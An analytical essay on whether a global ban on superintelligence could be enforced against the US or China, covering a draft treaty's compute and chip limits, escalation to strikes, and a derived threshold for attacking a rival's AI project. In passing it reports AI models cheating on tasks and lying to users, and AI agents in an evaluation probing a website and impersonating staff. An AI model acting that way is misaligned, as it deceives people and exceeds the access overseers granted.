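# Whether great-power rivalry would block enforcement of a global ban on dangerous AI

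## What it would take to enforce an AI ban on a great power

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several AI companies say they intend to, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban it worldwide first. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree on a safe way to build superintelligence and the public strongly supports building it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would turn such a prohibition into law. The institute has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

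A ban here means an international agreement that forbids anyone from building AI above a stated limit. Enforcement means the actions other states take against a state that breaks or refuses the ban, from sanctions to sabotage to armed attack. These measures have sometimes worked against small countries, but it is much less clear that they would work against a great power, meaning a state so strong that no other can force it to comply without risking a major war. For AI, the main great powers are the United States and China, where most of the leading development happens, and Russia, because of its nuclear arsenal.

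### The sceptical argument

Critics doubt that anyone would enforce a ban on such a state. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban works only if it binds every state capable of building superintelligence.
2. Some of those states have nuclear weapons.
3. Forcing a nuclear-armed state to comply risks a major war.
4. A government will run that risk only if it thinks catastrophe very likely otherwise.
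5. Experts do not agree that catastrophe is very likely.
6. So no government would enforce the ban on a nuclear-armed state that refused it.

Supporters of a ban accept part of the sceptical argument, and they hold premise 1 as firmly as the critics do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would fail once the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They also concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. But their plan has the United States and China lead the enforcing coalition, and they think the two could bring in or suppress everyone else. The sceptical argument is strongest if one of those two countries refuses the ban.

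Premise 4 relies on an unstated action threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a state would rather attack a rival's project than leave it alone. That threshold must depend on how bad the war would be and how likely the attack is to work. Premise 5 leaves out the spread of expert opinion, in which many put the chance of extinction at around one in ten. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance unacceptable, and by the standards of the nuclear industry they are plainly right. But a risk that is far too high for a state to run at home can still be too low to justify bombing another country's data centre. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating those two judgements.

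There is also a gap between premise 5 and the conclusion. Governments could become alarmed without an expert consensus, and might not be alarmed even with one. The conclusion follows only if division among experts will keep governments unconvinced, which is a political assumption that one bad accident could prove false.

### Why control is in doubt, and why chips matter

Supporters of the ban fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers or set a goal in them by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot yet stop present models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, and they expect harder versions of the problem to appear only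 once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Such a system might kill people to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing an aim that takes no account of human survival. If AI takes over AI research, the final progress to superintelligence might take months or a few years. This argument extrapolates from small failures to a very large one, and experts disagree about whether that is justified. Small failures are still occurring. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports that in October 2026 AI agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the group's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

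A ban is conceivable because building these systems takes an enormous amount of hardware. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, a standard AI chip made by the American firm Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need more than 650 years to train GPT-4. Training it in three months would take about 2,700 chips at full speed, and more in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is some 24 times higher, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. Few companies can make such chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)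 estimates, partly from satellite images, that one Chinese centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Hardware on this scale gives states something to count when they verify that others are complying with a ban. Counting hardware could become less reliable, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of chips.

### The American and Chinese frontier in late 2026

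Three American companies lead the field, and all three released new models in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max between the 9th and the 18th. The Anthropic and OpenAI models top Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. None of these models is superintelligent as defined above. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

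China's best AI models are probably about seven months behind America's. That was their average lag on Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025, when the lag ranged from four to 14 months and every model at the frontier was American. Later tests found similar lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, though on cyber tasks it matched a model only four months older. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind. The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests it could reach nine months as export controls have more effect and American firms crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's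 outputs.

Stanford's AI Index, a well-known measure, shows a closer race. According to MeriTalk, the index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. A margin in score is not the same as a lag in months, and the figure predates the autumn's releases, but the "seven months" estimate still depends on the test used.

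The gap in hardware is far larger. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger centre has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity and trained people, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a limited supply of advanced chips and memory holds it back. The software that runs Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

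Washington can slow Chinese AI training without using force, by withholding chips, while Beijing has less leverage of this kind over American companies. Yet judging by current progress, the first project to cross an agreed limit would be American. A frightened China would then have to stop the United States, which is a more difficult case than the one people in Washington tend to imagine, where the United States has to stop China.

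### Accept, agree or coerce

Suppose a government has convincing evidence that a rival will be able to deploy far more advanced AI within two years. The government can accept this, agree with the rival on limits before then, or try to coerce it.

A great power might accept a rival's building the system, and there are precedents for this. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, or the hydrogen bomb a few years later, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power without going to war. But the rival alone would then decide how carefully to test the system and what to use it for.

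An agreement would settle safety and permitted uses in advance, and a ban is its strictest form. Safety is easier to negotiate than permitted uses, since no government wants a system that acts against its makers. Permitted uses are harder to agree on because a system that helps develop medicines may also help develop weapons.

Coercion starts with sanctions, then escalates to covert sabotage and finally to the threat of military strikes. A rich country can withstand sanctions for years, and sabotage usually delays a determined programme without ending it. When a measure falls short, the coercing state has a reason to try something harsher. Still, some threat of coercion may help make an agreement possible, because a government may negotiate only out of fear of the consequences of refusing.

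The harshest measure on that list would normally be a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a danger that is not yet imminent. Such an attack on a rival's data centre is easiest early in construction, but that is also when there is the least evidence that the centre will be dangerous.

A state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can lose a war and still destroy the winner's cities, so even an easy attack on it is frightening. It is hard to believe that any government would answer the sabotage of one computing site with a nuclear strike. The danger for the attacker is a chain of smaller reprisals that neither side can stop, which is why premise 3 is stated as a risk of war.

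A deal is also hard to reach when neither side can be sure that the other will keep it later, which is known as the commitment problem. For example, a café owner might teach an apprentice all her recipes if he promises never to open a shop next door. He may mean it, but once he has the recipes, she can't make him keep his promise. With AI, the worry is that a state that cheats and wins might become too strong for anyone to punish, so even a sincere promise today is little assurance that the state will keep it when it has the most to gain from breaking it.

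### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about a ban often treat these as one question:

- Will the rivals sign?
- Will they comply once they have signed?
- Will the others see a breach?
- Will anyone punish it?

Whether each side signs a ban depends on what it thinks it would give up. The United States would give up its lead, and its companies would have to halt in the middle of fierce competition. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer.

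Compliance depends partly on a government's ability to police its own companies, so a government could sign in good faith and still fail to comply. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Outsiders could detect a breach more easily from chips and buildings than from research, which leaves fewer traces.

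The sceptical argument directly addresses only the last question, and a ban might survive even if the answer there is no. If both governments fear superintelligence whoever builds it, each would rather both stopped than both raced, and each may keep the ban because breaking it would restart the other's programme. The penalty for cheating would then be the end of the deal, so enforcement would not require bombing. This works only if the other side learns of a breach early enough to respond. A country that starts seven months behind and learns of the cheating late may never catch up, and nobody knows how long a cheat would need to get from a permitted system to superintelligence.

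## The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, most with notes on precedents from arms control. Article I forbids members to build superintelligence or to allow work on their territory that brings it materially closer. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose.

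### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers may train without asking anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
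- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
- Models that already exist may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The top limit is low by present standards. GPT-4 used about 21 times that much computation in 2023, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is roughly 500 times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and nobody can recall them, but no company could train a successor on the same scale.

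The operators of a secret data centre could ignore any limit on training, so the treaty restricts chips as well. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. This assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, using a faster, less precise number format and spending half its time waiting. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

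Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they want to do it here because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. So the treaty restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

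The agreement's restrictions on AI research are probably the hardest part to police. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that small efforts would be harder to notice.

### Who would run it

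The treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would act only when both agreed, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run in the middle band, so an inspector from either country could stop a project in the other.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead proposes a council with 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The draft accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A simple majority of the council can order a surprise inspection, so other countries could outvote Washington and Beijing. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that, and the two-member council looks more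 realistic. But the two-member council has a serious weakness, because its surprise inspections need consensus and either power can therefore block an inspection of itself.

The two powers would then have to bring in everyone else before the next developer caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect within a couple of years. That developer would only have reached today's frontier, so a pact between the two powers could delay superintelligence for longer.

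The main inducement is access to chips. Sales of AI chips to members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Most countries could not get around such an embargo, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC depends on. Reluctant states would also face sanctions. This pressure would probably be enough to bring in nearly every country outside the council. Russia is the obvious doubtful case, since it has lived under sanctions for years.

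### From a complaint to a military strike

Enforcement gets harsher in steps:

1. A member that suspects another raises a concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend the measures below.
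4. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military force.

A member may use force only on credible evidence and in proportion to the threat. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. In an emergency it can skip the earlier steps. The council reviews the attack afterwards.

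This procedure could work as written against a small state, but the United States or China could block most of the intermediate steps. The accused power can veto the inspection and the finding of a violation, and it has another veto at the Security Council. The other power would then have only its own intelligence, its own sanctions and finally force. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear-armed government that has already decided to break the ban is unlikely to keep that promise while missiles are hitting its data centres.

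The treaty also permits force without requiring it. Members must help with reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not obstruct them. Even a perfectly drafted treaty would therefore leave each government to decide at the time whether the danger justified a war. The text does make it clearer what other governments might do, and Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the threat of force more likely to deter.

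Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. A state can leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, the others may still attack it. The United States seems unlikely to dismantle its own AI industry while leaving a treaty it no longer wants.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either side could permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep running. Or the two powers could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if either power quit the agreement. These measures address the commitment problem more directly than a threat of bombing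 does, because they remove some of a state's ability to break the agreement. It would also be very hard to persuade any defence ministry to accept them.

### Getting there from here

Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI replies in its *Summary* (2026) of the agreement that many policies gain political support suddenly. It suggests that a crisis, a near miss, public pressure or better-informed officials could change minds.

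It also proposes a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids, and would start counting their own chips. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. This route is much easier to imagine than a sudden halt, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But the early steps require far less than the halt itself, which might last decades. Warning each other about training runs would show that the governments want to avoid surprises, but not that they are willing to give up the technology.

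### Would fear for their own survival be enough?

Supporters of a ban argue that it serves each state's own interest, even among rivals. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, because it would die along with everyone else. It would want the treaty and would help enforce it out of fear. They think people who expect cheating are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They agree that such a leader might gamble, but think those odds are badly wrong because nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence.

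The argument holds even if some leaders are not convinced. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. An unconvinced president elsewhere would probably not defy them. But there is no comparable coalition against the United States, and perhaps none against China. Those two countries' compliance would therefore depend almost entirely on persuading their leaders, including future ones, for as long as the ban lasts.

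Moderate worry about extinction could be enough for a government to prefer a ban, even if it doesn't share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. Suppose every rival has really stopped, and an American president thinks there is a probability *p* that an American superintelligence would escape control and kill everyone. If *G* is the value of controlling a superintelligence and *L* is the loss from extinction, building one looks worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). A president who thinks extinction is 50 times as bad as dominance is good would stop at any *p* above about 2%. With a ratio of 10, the limit is about 9%, so the president would accept a 5% risk and build it.

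That conclusion depends on the rivals having stopped. Suppose the president puts the risk of extinction at 5% if American engineers build superintelligence first and 30% if Chinese engineers do, and expects whoever finishes first to prevent the other from finishing. If China has a probability *c* of successfully cheating on the ban, the risk under the ban is 30% times *c*, which is lower than 5% only if *c* is below one in six. With these invented numbers, a president who cared only about survival would refuse to sign if *c* seemed higher than that. If the president thought the risk was the same whichever country finished first, the ban would be safer unless China was certain to cheat successfully.

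This seems to me the weakest point in the supporters' case, because leaders can be very frightened of superintelligence in general while trusting their own side to handle it. Some company heads already behave this way. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and report that Elon Musk joined the race partly because he thought it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues see this as a collective action problem that a treaty would solve. They may be right, but fear alone has not stopped the people closest to the technology.

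### The argument of spring 2026

Yudkowsky (2026) published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in spring 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2023 Yudkowsky had called for destroying rogue data centres, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* explains why he supports force by states but opposes violence by individuals. He argues that an attack on one executive or company would achieve nothing, because competitors would buy the same chips and carry on. Stopping 5% of AI research, in his view, would delay superintelligence slightly and save nobody. He argues that only a rule that applies everywhere can work, and that the force behind it should be predictable so that everyone knows how to avoid it.

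That is also why Yudkowsky wants the threat stated plainly. He points to Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990, who may have invaded their neighbours partly because they misread how other countries would respond. His main example is North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an illegal data centre, he would want the United States and China to warn it to shut the site down, and to destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks the risk is worth taking.

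North Korea is a convenient example, though, because it is weak and both superpowers are on the same side in this scenario. Sceptics worry about the case where one of those superpowers owns the data centre.

Critics who agreed with Yudkowsky about individual violence rejected his faith in treaties. Their best argument is that governments act on the payoffs they perceive, which may differ from the actual ones. Everyone may lose if anyone builds superintelligence, but many governments believe that the first to build it wins. A government with that belief will want to race whether its rival stops or continues, either to win or to avoid losing. By contrast, leaders in Washington and Moscow could both see that they would lose a nuclear war. On this view, a ban needs a scientific consensus first, and even that may not be enough. After scientists came to agree about climate change, most governments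 still did much less than the scientists advised.

Yudkowsky's defenders had reasonable answers. Climate scientists never agreed that warming would kill everyone, so the weak response to it tells us little about how governments would respond to a threat of extinction. Security officials may also take a danger seriously long before researchers agree on it. A large accident that people survived could quickly change how governments see the payoffs, though nobody should plan on having one. I find the first two answers fairly persuasive, but they show only that governments could change their minds, not that we should expect it soon. Some supporters of a treaty were gloomier. They thought the real obstacle was domestic, because the American government and the leading American companies had already chosen to race and stood to gain a great deal of money and power from it.

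The critics' second argument was that a great power can ignore its commitments, and that threats from governments with a habit of backing down will not deter anyone. They pointed to the enforcers' record under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain sent troops to fight.

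Defenders replied that Ukraine had received an enormous amount of military aid, and that nobody in Washington thought the war might end humanity. Both points are true. The Budapest Memorandum also never obliged anyone to fight for Ukraine, so it is a poor test of whether states keep promises to use force. But that distinction does not help the case for the AI treaty, which contains no such promise either. The Ukrainian case is better evidence for a narrower claim, that even a government willing to spend heavily against a nuclear power will try hard to avoid fighting it directly. A belief that extinction was at stake might overcome that reluctance, but the case provides no evidence on whether it would.

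### Does a flawed treaty help the cheats?

The critics' third and most troubling argument is that a treaty would help the wrong people if the most careful company obeyed it while an authoritarian government secretly continued. Some critics thought this could be worse than having no treaty, because they would rather risk a superintelligence that nobody controls than one controlled by a dictator. The Soviet Union had already broken a treaty this way, running a huge secret germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons.

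Defenders thought the critics had underestimated how much even an imperfectly enforced treaty slows countries down. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first tested a bomb 21 years later, in 2006, though the treaty was only one of several obstacles. Defenders also thought that a halt in the United States would gain a decade or more, since any rival would have to gather the chips and scientists and run a large programme for years while other countries watched. I know of no good evidence for so long a delay, but it seems right that a halt would slow countries that have been following the United States. Chinese companies could no longer train on the outputs of new American models or copy ideas that American researchers had already tested.

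Enforcing the agreement depends more on chips than on good intentions. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, 100,000 of them would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and match Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute in about two months. Anyone cheating in secret would have to collect and power the chips without being noticed, but a state that openly stopped complying could move fast.

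The drafters considered requiring states to dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option so that people could keep using today's AI. That choice makes the treaty more attractive to sign but also easier to break out of.

Whether a flawed treaty favours cheats depends on the flaw. A cheat that can use only small hidden clusters will probably make less progress than it would have in an open race, and the treaty is then worth having. But if a cheat can keep a large data centre running for a year, the critics are right that the treaty favours cheats.

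### Who else called for a ban in 2026

The 2026 campaigns built on the October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. The statement's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (2025) reported a poll released alongside the statement, in which 30% of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. The poll shows strong support for caution, but it doesn't show that Americans would support a war to enforce a ban.

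In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a British peer, called for a moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he accepts that superintelligence tempts military powers, but argues that they also risk losing control of their own weapons as they build more AI into them. A general can accept this version of the shared-interest argument without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Its weakness is that a general who fears losing control of a weapon will usually ask for better controls before agreeing to give the weapon up.

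Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has been the most persistent advocate of such a treaty. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, he argues that people control nuclear weapons, while a superintelligence would pursue its own aims, and that research on keeping control is falling behind. A reply in July, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping to design vaccines, and that a ban could block tools people need against other disasters. The reply is right that a ban has drawbacks, as Scher and colleagues also say, but its list of possible benefits does not show how likely people are to lose control.

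By September several AI company heads were calling for the industry to "pace" its progress. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replied that moving more slowly towards superintelligence would not reduce the danger of reaching it. Asked about China, he proposed starting with bilateral agreements and having the United States and its allies deter anyone else from building superintelligence.

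Legislators took up the idea in both countries. In Britain, Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of parliament and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back such legislation. The article suggests that governments accept higher economic costs once they see a technology as a security matter. That is plausible, but security ministries are also the most likely to want superintelligence for themselves.

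In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Punto Informatico's *Fino a 20 anni di prigione a chi sviluppa una superintelligenza*, the bill would punish individuals who develop superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was operating. It would also require the government to seek a global ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. The article described the bill as almost certain to stall in a Congress with a Republican majority. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a ban and said that action could not wait until 2027.

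## The call to destroy rogue data centres, and how sure a state would have to be

The idea of bombing data centres reached a wide audience on 29 March 2023, when TIME published an article by Yudkowsky. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap training compute, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the countries inside it should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to declare that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

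Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear war, and Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, came close to saying so. Two days after his article appeared, he replied that he had meant conventional weapons and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Vice's headline is crude but has some basis, since his article does put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing nuclear war. His reply is more alarming than the article in one respect, because he states explicitly that the strike should go ahead even if the data centre belongs to a nuclear power that has threatened to answer with nuclear weapons.

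As in his later essay, Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce all this well in advance. In his example, Britain, the United States and China act together against a large cluster in Russia. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance prepared to attack a non-member would be extraordinary. But he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

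### The brinkmanship critique

The day after the article appeared, a pseudonymous writer answered it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. titotal (2023), in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, conceded that the plan might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thought catastrophe almost certain. Most of the forum's readers thought it much less likely, and titotal argued that by their own estimates the plan was a terrible one. (The "x-risk" of the title is existential risk, which covers human extinction and disasters of similar weight.)

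titotal imagines that Xi Jinping becomes convinced AI is about to kill everyone. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, after which China will bomb the data centres of Silicon Valley. titotal puts the chance that Washington complies at under 1%. American officials would suspect a bluff, and they would fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who had been watching. They would probably hide their data centres and speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons. At the deadline China would have to back down, having made things worse, or attack and risk a nuclear war. The example is a good one partly because the first project to frighten a rival government will probably be American.

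titotal also argued that a world worried enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have much better options. It could spend trillions on making AI safe and cut a defiant state off from chips, trade and the internet. The probability of catastrophe would then be lower than it is today, which weakens the case for bombing anyone. titotal thought it wrong, too, to bomb a country like Uganda for building a medical AI in breach of a treaty it had never signed.

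In one of the good replies, a commenter called RobertM argued that enforcing a treaty is different from blackmail. A blackmailer who gets his way can come back for more, whereas these governments would want only that no such data centre exist. This answers the fear of endless ultimatums fairly well, provided the target believes that the enforcers want nothing else. RobertM admitted that officials today would not believe it, but thought they might in a world that had already managed to pass such a treaty. But a state that refuses to sign is the one least likely to have changed its mind.

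Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, pointed out that bombing would be a last resort. Larks compared the treaty with the law against murder, which everyone takes seriously but which still needs armed police to enforce it. But police can overpower almost any murderer without endangering the city they protect, and nobody can overpower a nuclear-armed state that safely. The commenter dsj noted that most treaties depend on milder penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of the other side's compliance.

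titotal then narrowed the question. Take two treaties that are identical except that one has a clause about bombing data centres in nuclear-armed countries. They differ only when such a country starts building clusters and every other measure has failed, and at that point the clause leads straight back to the Xi ultimatum. titotal allowed for one exception. If an AI from a cluster of the size used for GPT-4 had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard large clusters as a kind of super-bomb, and then the clause could work.

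This comparison of two treaties is the right one to make, but it omits that the clause might deter a country from ever starting to build, if that country expected an attack. It also doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe would have to be to make an attack worthwhile. titotal thought that Yudkowsky's near-certainty might be enough and that most readers' estimates were not, which leaves open a wide range of probabilities in between.

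### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose a government must choose between attacking a rival's AI project and leaving it alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the probability of catastrophe if the project goes on
- *q*, the probability that the attack averts the catastrophe
- *L*, the loss if the catastrophe happens
- *r*, the added risk of a major war if the government attacks
- *W*, the loss in that war

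If the government leaves the project alone, its expected loss is *pL*. If it attacks, the attack fails to avert the catastrophe with probability 1 − *q*, so an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)*L* remains, and the risk of war adds *rW*. Attacking is better when

*p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *rW* < *pL*

which simplifies to *pqL* > *rW*. The government should therefore attack only if

*p* > *rW*/(*qL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends on the ratio of *W* to *L*, so a state only has to judge how bad the war would be compared with the end of the world. The four cases below use invented numbers.

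| Added risk of war (*r*) | War loss relative to catastrophe (*W*/*L*) | Chance the attack averts it (*q*) | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 20% | 125% |

The sceptics' fourth premise was that a government will risk a major war only if it thinks catastrophe is very likely otherwise. If the threshold for attacking is a 6% chance of catastrophe, the premise is false, because a government that accepted the 10% estimate common among experts would attack. If the threshold is 30% or 50%, the premise is roughly right. If it is 125%, the premise is too weak, because no probability can exceed 100%, so the government would not attack even if it were certain that the project would kill everyone.

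Much of the variation in the threshold comes from *q*, the attack's chance of success. The first two cases differ only in *q*, and the threshold is five times higher in the second. Because *p* and *q* are multiplied together, halving the chance of success weakens the case for attack as much as halving *p*, the chance of catastrophe, though the public argument is almost entirely about *p*.

There are good reasons to think *q* would be low. The attacker has to find the right building and destroy it, the rival must be unable to rebuild elsewhere in time, and no one else must complete the project instead. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, *q* is about 41%. At 60% each, it is about 13%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites to eventually make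 huge data centres unnecessary. They also describe a government that fires missiles at the wrong data centre because its rival has started to hide the real work, and so takes on the full risk of nuclear escalation without stopping that work.

Yudkowsky's own argument against attacking single AI companies implies that *q* is near zero while everyone else is still racing. The same reasoning applies to governments. If ten projects are equally dangerous, destroying one of them barely reduces the risk. If nearly everyone obeyed a ban, *q* would be much higher, because the rogue project might be the only one left. So bombing makes more sense as the last step in enforcing a ban that mostly works than as a substitute for one.

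The ratio *W*/*L* depends on whose losses count. Someone who cares about all the generations that might still be born will think extinction far worse than even a terrible war, because the war would leave survivors. If *W*/*L* is 0.01, the threshold in the last case falls from 125% to 2.5%. A president who mainly cares about Americans alive today will see much less difference, since a full nuclear war could kill most of them. If *W*/*L* is 1, the threshold in the first case rises from 6% to 20%. Some people who seem to disagree about the odds of doom may actually disagree about this ratio.

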